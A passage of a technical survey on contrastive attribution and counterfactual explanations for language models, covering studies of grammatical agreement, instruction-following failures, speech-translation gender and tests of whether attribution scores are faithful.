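|---|---|---|
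| Simple average | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Strongest foil only ("walking") | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Weighted by probability | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Log odds against either | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The simple average puts "dog" first, while the other three put "stop" first. A simple average over a whole vocabulary would be worse, because nearly all its tokens would be absurd foils. Eriksson and colleagues found that, with 200 bird species, the simple average gave almost the same heat maps as no contrast. Weighting by probability avoids this, but it still combines different reasons into one score. If "dog" distinguishes "barking" from "crying" and "stop" distinguishes it from "walking", two separate explanations are more informative than one combined score.

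Another approach is to start with a feature and look for the foils it counts against. Jacovi and colleagues masked the names and pronouns in biographies that their model had labelled "paralegal". This raised "attorney" relative to "paralegal" more than it raised any other profession. In the training data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men, so the model was probably using gender to tell the two similar jobs apart. An explanation of why the model chose "paralegal" rather than "composer" would have shown almost no sign of this.

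When a foil is longer than one token, comparing logits is no longer enough. The target and foil share a normaliser for the first token, so it cancels. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, each with its own normaliser, so we have to compare log probabilities instead.

Comparing only the first tokens can reverse the result. Suppose the foil is "chewing shoes", and removing "dog" has these effects:

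| | With "dog" | Without "dog" | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barking" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| "chewing" | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.69 |
| "shoes" after "chewing" | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.61 |

Against "chewing" alone, "dog" scores 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.70 in favour of "barking". Against the whole phrase "chewing shoes", it scores 1.39 − (0.69 + 1.61) = −0.91, which favours the foil. Both numbers are correct, but the second comparison is uneven because "barking" includes every continuation that begins with that word, while "chewing shoes" also specifies the next word. It might be fairer to compare "chewing shoes" with "barking loudly", or "barking" with all continuations that begin with "chewing". If the target and foil begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Orleans" do, that token offers no contrast, and the explanation has to start where they differ.

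## What contrastive attribution has shown about language models

The first evidence for contrastive explanations of language models came from three experiments by Yin and Neubig. They tested whether the explanations highlight the words that determine which option is grammatical, whether they help people predict a model's choices, and which foils depend on similar context.

### Agreement with grammar

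BLiMP is a collection of 67 sets of English sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, as with "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The plural "teenagers" requires "themselves", so a good explanation of why a model predicts "themselves" rather than "herself" should highlight "teenagers". Yin and Neubig wrote rules that find the decisive word in each pair for 12 of the sets (their detailed results list 11). They then explained the predictions of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

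One of their measures, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the decisive word always gets the highest score and 0.5 if it always comes second. Random scores do fairly well because the sentences are short. These are some of the results for GPT-2:

| Decisive word and prediction | Random scores | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
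| "teenagers" … "themselves" | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| "this mouse" | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| "this upset child" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Averaged over the sets, the contrastive explanations agreed with grammar better than the ordinary ones, and the gain was usually larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction. This is probably because ordinary gradient × input favours the last word before the prediction. It almost always finds "this" in phrases like "this mouse", where "this" comes right before the noun, but does worse than random when an adjective separates them.

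An explanation's agreement with grammar is evidence of its faithfulness only if the model uses the grammatical cue. In another BLiMP sentence, "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb has to agree with "sketch". If GPT-2 instead matched the verb to the nearest noun, a faithful explanation would highlight "lights" and score poorly. One could check whether GPT-2 uses "sketch" by changing it to "sketches" and seeing whether the model's preference moves to "don't". Contrastive erasure's poor result for "this mouse" could likewise mean either that GPT-2 made little use of "this" or that the method failed to detect its use.

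A low score for an ordinary explanation doesn't mean it is unfaithful either. "Teenagers" determines the choice between "themselves" and "herself", but other words may matter more to why the model predicts a pronoun at all. The experiment supports the claim that contrast can isolate one of the decisions involved in predicting a word.

Some examples from translation show the same thing. In one, an English-to-French model was translating "You cannot bring your dog here" and had already written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener". The ordinary explanation of the next word, "votre", highlighted only English words. The explanation of why the model chose "votre" rather than the informal "ton" also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", which had already set a polite tone.

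### Guessing what GPT-2 predicted

The second experiment measured simulatability, which is how well a person given an explanation can predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, such as "herself" and "himself", and guessed which one had the higher probability under GPT-2. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements, 800 for each type of explanation. GPT-2's prediction was correct for half of the sentences, so students could not do well just by choosing the correct word.

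| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Found useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast improved accuracy by 1.6 points for gradient × input and 1.5 points for erasure, or 13 and 12 more correct guesses out of 800. The best explanation was only about four points better than no explanation. Yin and Neubig's statistical model, which allowed for differences between students and word pairs, estimated the gain from contrast at 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance.

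The source of the gain is also unclear. In the table, most of it comes from sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, but the statistical model shows a gain only where GPT-2 was right. The students found contrastive erasure useful much more often than ordinary erasure, which is a larger effect but concerns how helpful the explanations seemed.

### Foils that depend on similar context

In the third experiment, Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words in each part of speech as targets and 10,000 common tokens as foils. They explained each target against each foil across 500 sentences, joined each foil's scores into one list, and grouped foils with similar lists.

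Many of the groups made linguistic sense. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "man", another contained "fruit", "ship", "acid" and other words for inanimate things. For "black", one group contained colours and another contained nationalities and places. In a sentence about using general relativity for a calculation, "relativity" counted towards "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes. The scores also gave clues to GPT-2's mistakes. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential words often included a gender-neutral name or one of the opposite gender.

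These groups say less about contrast than they seem to. With gradient × input, the list for a foil is the target's scores minus the foil's own scores. The target's scores are the same in every list, so they cancel when we compare two foils:

[A(t) − A(f₁)] − [A(t) − A(f₂)] = A(f₂) − A(f₁)

If the scores were not rescaled first, the target affects the groups only through the choice of sentences. The method then groups words whose own logits respond to similar context. Those groups are still informative about GPT-2, but ordinary explanations of the foils would have produced the same ones.

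### Do people explain by contrast?

One argument for contrastive explanations is that people explain things by contrast. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested whether contrast brings a model's explanations closer to human ones. They collected 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some annotators marked the words that explained why a person was described as, for example, a surgeon, while others marked those that explained why the person was described as a surgeon rather than a physician.

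People marked about eight words without a foil and four with one. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. A physician has a medical degree too, so a contrast should remove this kind of shared evidence. But annotations made with a foil agreed with those made without one about as well as annotations within each set agreed with each other, so people were mostly choosing from the same words.

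The models' contrastive explanations matched the words the annotators had marked about as well as the ordinary ones did, whichever question the annotators had answered. The difference was at most 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Eberle and colleagues kept only as many of the model's top words as the annotators had marked, so a contrastive explanation could not score better by being shorter.

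For some models, contrast hardly changed the explanation. The rank correlation between contrastive and ordinary explanations was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. With only five professions, an ordinary explanation may already highlight what sets one apart from the rest. Of the three models, only T5 produced its label as text. Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrast is most useful for models that generate text, but they did not test free-form generation.

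The human annotations are also a poor standard for faithfulness, because an explanation can match them better by leaving out words the model used. The annotators didn't mark gendered words, but these were often among the five highest-scoring words in the models' explanations for "nurse" and "surgeon". In the data, 91% of nurses were women and 85% of surgeons were men, so the models may well have used gender.

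### Tracing a wrong token back through the layers

These experiments used short texts and mostly older models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied contrastive attribution to failures on four common benchmarks, using small Qwen3 models. The target is the first token at which the response went wrong, and the foil is a token that would have corrected it.

They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit difference and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. In its simplest form, if input i adds zᵢⱼ to the value of unit j, it receives this share of the unit's relevance Rⱼ:

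Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose one input contributes 8 to a unit and another contributes −2, giving the unit a value of 6, and the unit has a relevance of 3. The first input receives 3 × 8/6 = 4 and the second 3 × (−2)/6 = −1. The shares add up to 3, so no relevance is lost. An input that feeds several units receives a share from each. In this case, a positive score means that a token favoured the wrong output, and a negative score means that it favoured the correct one.

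Attention and other parts of a transformer are not simple sums, so they need their own rules. Tan and colleagues used a version called AttnLRP, which does not preserve total relevance exactly. It needs only one backward pass with modified gradients, which makes it practical for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. Tan and colleagues also traced how relevance moves between layers by running backward passes from individual hidden states, several at a time, and drew the strongest connections as a graph.

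Like the deconvolutional network, LRP changes the rules of the backward pass, so we can't assume that its scores predict what happens when a token is removed. To check this, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and always worked, while plain gradients took 3.7 tokens and failed in two cases. The scores seem to find tokens that matter to the choice, but Tan and colleagues didn't compare the results with masking random tokens, and they counted any new top choice as a success, even another wrong one.

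### What the failures had in common

Many failures have no suitable pair of tokens to contrast. Four large language models each looked for the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement that led to a correct response, starting with the model's own ten most probable tokens. They required a logit difference above 1, which means the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the right one.

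| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | Long tasks that require using tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% |

Tan and colleagues excluded about two thirds of the failures on GAIA2 and IFEval because no replacement token led to a correct response. On EvalPlus, they often could not identify the first wrong token. The findings therefore apply to failures that one token could have prevented, which may differ from those that build up over many steps. When they tried other foils in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten strongest tokens stayed the same, so the exact choice of foil may matter less than whether one exists.

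They sorted the failures by hand. On every benchmark except MATH, the input tokens' scores alone suggested an explanation for most failures. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. In one case, the task was to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the prompt counted against the comma in the model with 4 billion parameters, but not in the smallest one.

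In other failures, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. One programming task was to find the even digits between two numbers a and b, which could come in either order. The small model began its loop with "range(a" where "range(min" would have worked. Attribution gave a high score to "(a" in the function's first line, so the model may have copied it from there.

In one set of 20 IFEval failures, 14 showed too little weight on relevant tokens, one showed too much on irrelevant tokens, and five showed both. The sorting was partly subjective. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on the pattern in only 39% of IFEval cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. Afterwards they agreed on 83% of EvalPlus cases.

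We learn little from the most common pattern beyond the failure itself. If a model writes a comma after an instruction not to, we already know that the instruction had too little effect. The scores add information when they distinguish an instruction that had no effect from one whose effect other tokens outweighed.

One IFEval failure was of the second kind. The model had to first repeat the request word for word, then suggest two names for a tonic in double angle brackets. It repeated the request but then wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket. The logit difference was 5.25, which made "First" about 190 times as probable as the bracket. The brackets in the prompt had clearly negative scores, so they did affect the prediction.

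The graph shows how relevance built up over the layers. The scores for "First" and for the bracket grew at a similar rate until layer 16, where the bracket's score rose from 6.72 to 14.0 in magnitude and overtook that of "First". The increase came from earlier words in the instruction, such as "brackets". After that, "First" made large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the bracket did so only at layers 22 and 24, and "First" ended up ahead. This is a detailed hypothesis about the computation, but Tan and colleagues did not change the activity at those layers to see whether the output changed.

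Failures on MATH were much harder to explain, and many remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the small model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4. The next digit should have been 1, since the correct value is about 1.415, but the model ranked 0 higher. It may have given every number in the problem its proper weight and still calculated the power incorrectly, which a list of token scores can't show.

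Tan and colleagues also used the structure of the graphs to look for types of failure. They grouped 23 cases by how relevance built up over the layers, and again by where it came from. The two groupings matched no better than chance, so the graphs did not provide a natural classification.

### Larger models and further training

The researchers gave the smallest model's IFEval failures to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most logit differences became smaller or changed sign, so the larger models usually preferred the correct token. The instruction's total score, such as that of a ban on commas, was zero or slightly positive in the smallest model and clearly negative in the larger ones. Where the larger models still failed, the scores hardly changed with size.

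Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the result was predictable, because they chose cases that the smallest model got wrong by a clear margin, and almost any reasonable model would do better on those. The scores also roughly divide up the logit difference, so when it falls, some of them must fall too. The more informative finding is that part of the fall came from the instruction itself. The scores of the task description and of the model's own earlier words also fell.

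A second comparison followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model, through its later training. The researchers collected IFEval failures after 1,000 steps of training on example responses and explained the same choices at later stages. The largest change came by step 2,000, mainly because the task description and the model's earlier words favoured the wrong token less. The instruction's score fell more steadily. Later reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because the earlier training had already corrected most of these errors. Every case was a failure at the first stage, so the selection problem applies here too.

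### A speaker's voice and grammatical gender

Contrast is useful in speech translation. An Italian translation of "I am curious" has to use either the feminine "curiosa" or the masculine "curioso", but the English words do not indicate which. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied what in the recording led a model to choose one form over the other. They divided the spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time, into thousands of small segments, masked random combinations of them, and measured how the probabilities of the two forms changed.

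When Conti and colleagues subtracted changes in plain probability, the resulting contrastive maps did not isolate gender, because evidence shared by the two gendered forms does not cancel on that scale. For French translations, the correlation between these maps and the ordinary ones was 0.93. It fell to 0.33 when they instead used the target's share of the two forms' combined probability, as Jacovi and colleagues had done for text.

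They also had to compare whole words, which can consist of several tokens. In one Italian sentence, the model generated "studentessa" (a female student), made up of the tokens "studente" and "ssa". Multiplying the token probabilities gave 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for the masculine "studente", but nearly all of the 0.908 came from cases where "studente" was the start of the longer word. The probability of "studente" as a complete word was only 0.004.

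To test the maps, Conti and colleagues masked the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram. Among the cases where the model still wrote either the feminine or the masculine form, masking the top 5% changed more than 70% of feminine French forms to masculine. For masculine forms, the proportion that changed never rose much above 30%. This may be because masculine is the default, and the model chooses it without relying on any particular sound that could be masked.

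A follow-up study, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), provided evidence for this by replacing the model's representation of the audio with zeros. The model then strongly favoured masculine forms, which on average had 74% to 81% of the combined probability of the masculine and feminine forms, depending on the language. The recording must therefore have provided the evidence for many of the feminine forms.

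In the maps, "I" was the highest-scoring word in 36% to 46% of the examples where masking changed the gender, compared with 25% to 33% of all examples. The word is the same for every speaker, so the model was presumably using the speaker's voice. The highest scores were for formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels and also vary between speakers. Researchers had assumed that such models rely on pitch instead. Pitch may still contribute, because the masked areas almost always included some of its frequencies.

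These findings come from only the 37% to 47% of this model's examples in which masking up to 20% of the spectrogram changed the gender. The other examples may depend on different cues, or on cues spread so widely that enough of them remain when a small area is masked. A second type of model, which was less accurate about gender, relied on "I" much less often.

Contrastive attribution can score a model's internal components instead of its input tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) does this by comparing the components' contributions with and without a negation in the prompt. It concludes that models handle negation mainly by building a representation of the negated meaning, and to a lesser extent by suppressing the answer that would have been right without the negation.

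## Changing the prompt until the answer changes: counterfactual explanations

Attribution scores show which parts of an input mattered, but not what would have to change for the output to be different. A counterfactual explanation answers that question with an edited input that produces another output. If a model labels "a dull but honest film" negative and "a sharp but honest film" positive, the second text is a counterfactual explanation of the first label. Finding one means solving

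minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the original input, x′ the edited one, f the model and d the size of the edit.

A good edit is valid (it changes the output), minimal (it changes little of the text) and fluent (it reads like ordinary text). These requirements can conflict. Replacing a whole negative review with a rave will almost certainly change the label, but a reader learns nothing about the original. Deleting a single word is minimal but may leave the sentence ungrammatical.

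"Minimal" can also mean either that no smaller edit changes the answer, or only that no part of the edit would change it alone. An edit that needs all five of its changes is minimal in the second sense, even if a different edit would need just one.

### MiCE: training a model to make the edits

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite a classifier's inputs. MiCE works as follows:

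1. Take a text, mask the words with the largest gradients for its label, and put the label in front. Train the editor to restore the missing words, so that it learns which words go with which label.
2. To explain a prediction, mask the most influential words but put a different label in front. The editor now fills the gaps with words that suit that label.
3. Run the classifier on the candidates, and use binary search to look for the smallest share of words that has to be masked to change the prediction.
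4. If nothing works, keep the three best candidates and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

Each round after the first takes 180 runs of the classifier.

| Task | Label changed | Size of edit, relative to length of text | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup topics | 99% | 26% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a text | 92% | 33% | 0.98 |

The fluency figure compares how hard the edited and original texts are for a language model to predict, with 1 meaning no difference. It somewhat overstates the fluency of the edits because Ross and colleagues calculated it with T5, and the editor is also a version of T5.

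One edit changed the "7/10" at the end of a glowing review to "4/10", which was enough to make the film-review classifier's prediction negative. Across 902 small edits, MiCE changed numerical ratings unusually often. Ross and colleagues suggest that the classifier may ignore the text of a review that includes a rating. The change to "4/10" shows only that a low rating can outweigh the praise. Deleting "7/10" would test whether the classifier can recognise the praise without a rating.

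### CELL: edits for generated text

A written response has no label to change. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, instead have the user choose a score that compares the new response with the old one. An edit counts as valid if the score passes a threshold. They tried three scores:

- **Contradiction.** A model trained to detect contradictions estimates the probability that the new response contradicts the old one. CELL subtracts the probability it gives for the old response contradicting itself, which should be close to zero.
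- **Preference.** A model trained to judge helpfulness compares the two responses, and the score is the difference between their probabilities of being the better one.
- **Different summaries.** The score is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b), where a is the similarity of the two prompts and b that of the two responses. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.74.

CELL splits the prompt into single words or short groups of words, masks some of them and has T5 fill the gaps. The simple version tries every piece, keeps the best edit, then repeats this with the remaining pieces. This can require 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 responses for a prompt of 20 words, and more than 80,000 for an article of 400 words.

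The full version uses a fixed number of responses. It starts from several edited prompts, some new edits of the original and some built on earlier attempts. It tries a few further edits of each, keeps the most promising prompts, and tries more edits of those. For example, it might try three edits of each of eight prompts, then six of each of four, then twelve of each of two, so that every round uses 24 responses. On long articles, the number of responses it needed levelled off.

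In tests on two Llama 3.1 models with 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found edits that produced a contradictory response for 58% to 79% of the prompts. These edits amounted to 19% to 32% of the prompt's length. CELL found edits that produced a less helpful response for 88% to 95% of the prompts.

Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with asking a language model to edit the prompt. CELL's edits led to contradictions 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the language model's edits. But CELL could keep trying until its contradiction score was high enough, while the language model had one attempt, so the result is better evidence for checking edits than for CELL's way of writing them.

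The contradiction score can also mislead, because it compares the responses without the prompts. If an edit changes "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of Spain?", the responses "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" contradict each other, but the model has only answered a different question.

### Two edits that both work

Suppose a shop's assistant receives this prompt: "A customer wants to return a jacket after 40 days and has no receipt. Should we give a refund?" It answers "No". Here are its answers to some edited versions:

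| Days since purchase | Receipt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | No |
| 20 | No | Yes |
| 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | Yes |

Changing "40" to "20" and changing "no receipt" to "the receipt" are both valid, small and fluent edits. In these cases the model refuses only when the return is late and the receipt is missing, so neither edit explains the refusal on its own. Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the model refuses late returns, and would wrongly expect "No" for a late return with a receipt. Someone who saw only the second would probably expect "No" for an on-time return without a receipt, which is also wrong.

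The two edits together do reveal this. If either problem were enough for a refusal, neither edit would work alone, and the smallest valid edit would fix both. A full set of small edits can therefore distinguish the either-word model from the both-words model, which Shapley values cannot do. However, most searches stop at the first edit that works. Some valid edits may also only add text, such as "The zip was broken when she bought it", and no word in the original prompt could receive credit for that.

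Real prompts often have several valid edits. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with people's edits on 76 film reviews where both changed the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed.

### What the edit brings in

The keyword program from the start of the report shows how a valid edit can mislead. Assume that it checks for positive words first:

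| Text | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The movie was great | None | Positive |
| The movie was | "great" removed | Positive |
| The movie was great, the ending bad | "bad" added | Positive |
| The movie was bad | Both | Negative |

Replacing "great" with "bad" changes the label, but deleting "great" or adding "bad" alone does not. The edit proves that the label depends on the old and new words together, given the rest of the text, but not that it depended on "great" being there.

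More edits can narrow this down. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent investigate odd behaviour in other models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the results of a programming function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Either removing the old names or introducing the new ones could have made the difference. But the error persisted with "upper" and "lower" and largely disappeared with "multiplier" and "offset", so names that suggest a range were the likely cause.

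Testing the effect of a fact is harder than testing the effect of a word, because other details may depend on the fact. If a job applicant had 20 years of experience instead of two, other parts of the application would differ too. *LIBERTy* (2026) reports that language models, like people, edit such texts by changing the fact in question and little else. The models' edits therefore score well when compared with human edits, but poorly when compared with texts generated from a known causal process.

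### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models often sample their words at random, so the answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) therefore define a change in the answer over many responses. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times with GPT-2 and scored the sentiment of each story. The average score was negative, and removing "horrible" made it positive, although many stories were still negative. Someone who wanted almost no very negative stories would need a different edit, and might not find one.

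They also had two small models continue news headlines and looked for words whose removal made a right-leaning article less likely. Even though they stopped after five explanations per headline, they found an average of 3.1 for one model and 4.8 for the other, mostly single words.

Some of these may be chance results, since each score came from only ten responses. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and masking a word has no effect, there is a 17% chance that fewer than five of the ten new articles will lean right. With twelve such words, we would expect about two false explanations. The risk is below 1% per word if the original rate is 80%.

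### Can a model supply its own counterfactuals?

It would be simpler to ask the model for a counterfactual. A doctor could ask what would have led it to classify a patient as low-risk, and the model might answer "a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135". The doctor can check this by entering the changed details in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the result.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether such edits are as small as possible. This requires knowing the model's answer to every possible input, so they used tasks with only two to four features. In one, the model had to judge whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They ran seven models on every combination of feature values (1,600 for the house task), then asked the models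 for counterfactuals.

They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a share of its range and averaging over the features. Suppose a model answers "no" for a house of 3,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the nearest "yes" is the same house with 4,000 square feet. The distance between the two is 0.03. The largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, is 0.64 from the original. It is a valid proposal because it also gets a "yes", but it overshoots by about 0.62. OpenAI's o3 proposed exactly this house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price above the limit.

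| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Smallest possible edit found, average over all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid edits, house task | 0.42 | 0.01 |

When the size of the edit was not limited, the models made edits so large that the answer was almost certain to change. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, they usually changed too little, so their explanations of their own behaviour were false.

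Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the failures: unstable answers and difficulty calculating distance. For one model, 91% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task, and o3 failed even though it compared distances correctly every time. In 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, they found no attempt to predict its own answer to the edited input. Telling that model to make this prediction raised the share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%.

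### Results from 2026

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of valid edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Having the model first name the reasons for its prediction made its edits smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked, but less often valid.

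However, success on film reviews may require little self-knowledge. Swapping "wonderful" for "dreadful" would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model can succeed by knowing English. A model would show self-knowledge only if its edits changed its own answers more reliably than those of other models. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close the edits were to the original text, but they did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked.

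*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) studied prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". In GPT-2, certain attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, promote repeating "good", while a competing circuit combines "Negative" with "good" to produce "bad". Adjusting key heads produced more successful reversals without larger edits. A failed edit may therefore come from a tendency to copy rather than an inability to identify what would change the model's judgement, which is another reason to separate the two skills.

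Medical questions are harder to edit by swapping adjectives. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a particular wrong answer right. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, did best at 63%, although it answered 87% of the original questions correctly.

In one success, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. But the target answer was always the first available alternative, even if no realistic change could make it correct. Another option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be correct only for a patient weighing 1 kg. Some failures therefore reflect impossible targets. Also, an automated judge, not a clinician, decided which changes were realistic.

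Ordinary explanations by newer models contain some information about how those models would answer other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models predicted each model's answers to slightly different cases, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. Seeing the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

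Evidence on whether models have special access to their own behaviour is mixed. In the same study, a model's own explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the errors than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own responses, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. But in a test with two small models, each learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself, so the training had apparently taught them facts that an outsider could learn equally well.

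*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models access to their own API, so they can run a given edited prompt and see their answer instead of having to predict it.

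## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Researchers have several tests of whether attribution scores are faithful, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the tests are not equivalent. A method can rank first on one test and near the bottom on another, so the assumptions behind each test matter.

### Removing and keeping the top words

The most common tests use only the ranking of the words. A deletion curve shows the model's output as a researcher removes words from the full text, starting with the highest-scoring one. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds words in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve should fall quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly.

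Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduce each curve to one number. For a text x of L words, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define them as

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top l words)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(the top l words alone)]

where l runs from 0 to L. Higher comprehensiveness is better, and so is lower sufficiency. Suppose the review with "great" and "superb" has one more word, "film", which has no effect. The probability of "positive" is still 0.92 with both positive words, 0.90 with one and 0.50 with neither. Here are the falls in probability for two rankings:

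| Ranking | Test | l = 0 | l = 1 | l = 2 | l = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, film | Remove top words | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.215 |
| great, superb, film | Keep top words | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| film, great, superb | Remove top words | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| film, great, superb | Keep top words | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.215 |

The sensible ranking scores better on both measures. Removing its top word alone barely changes the output, so the test detects the redundant evidence only because it also removes the second word.

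For language models, Sun uses the log probability of the answer and removes one to five tokens, or 1% to 5% of a long prompt. Log probabilities have no lower limit, so one prompt where the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.0001 counts about as much as four prompts where it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that when the output is longer, the model's memory can also hide the effect of removing the right sentence.

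Comparing two models by these scores is risky because the scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. With both words present, comprehensiveness is 0.33 for the either-word model and 0.67 for the both-words model. The two words are interchangeable in each model, so ranking them differently wouldn't change the score. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) describes a similar problem in real models, where those that rely on fewer features can get better scores, so it estimates the lowest and highest possible scores for each model.

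*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer can improve both scores without changing any prediction or explanation. The developer just has to make the model give its original answer a probability of 1 when only the highlighted words remain, and 0 when they are missing.

### When the test repeats the method

Suppose we score each word by its prediction difference, then test the scores by removing each word alone and checking whether the highest-scoring words cause the largest falls. This method always gets the best possible result, because the test repeats the measurement that produced the scores. Zhou and Shah prove this for two published tests. One of them measures the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of removing single words. On film reviews, the removal method got a perfect 1.000, while LIME got 0.527 and SHAP 0.369, but this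 doesn't show that LIME and SHAP are less faithful. Similarly, Shapley values automatically pass a test of whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.

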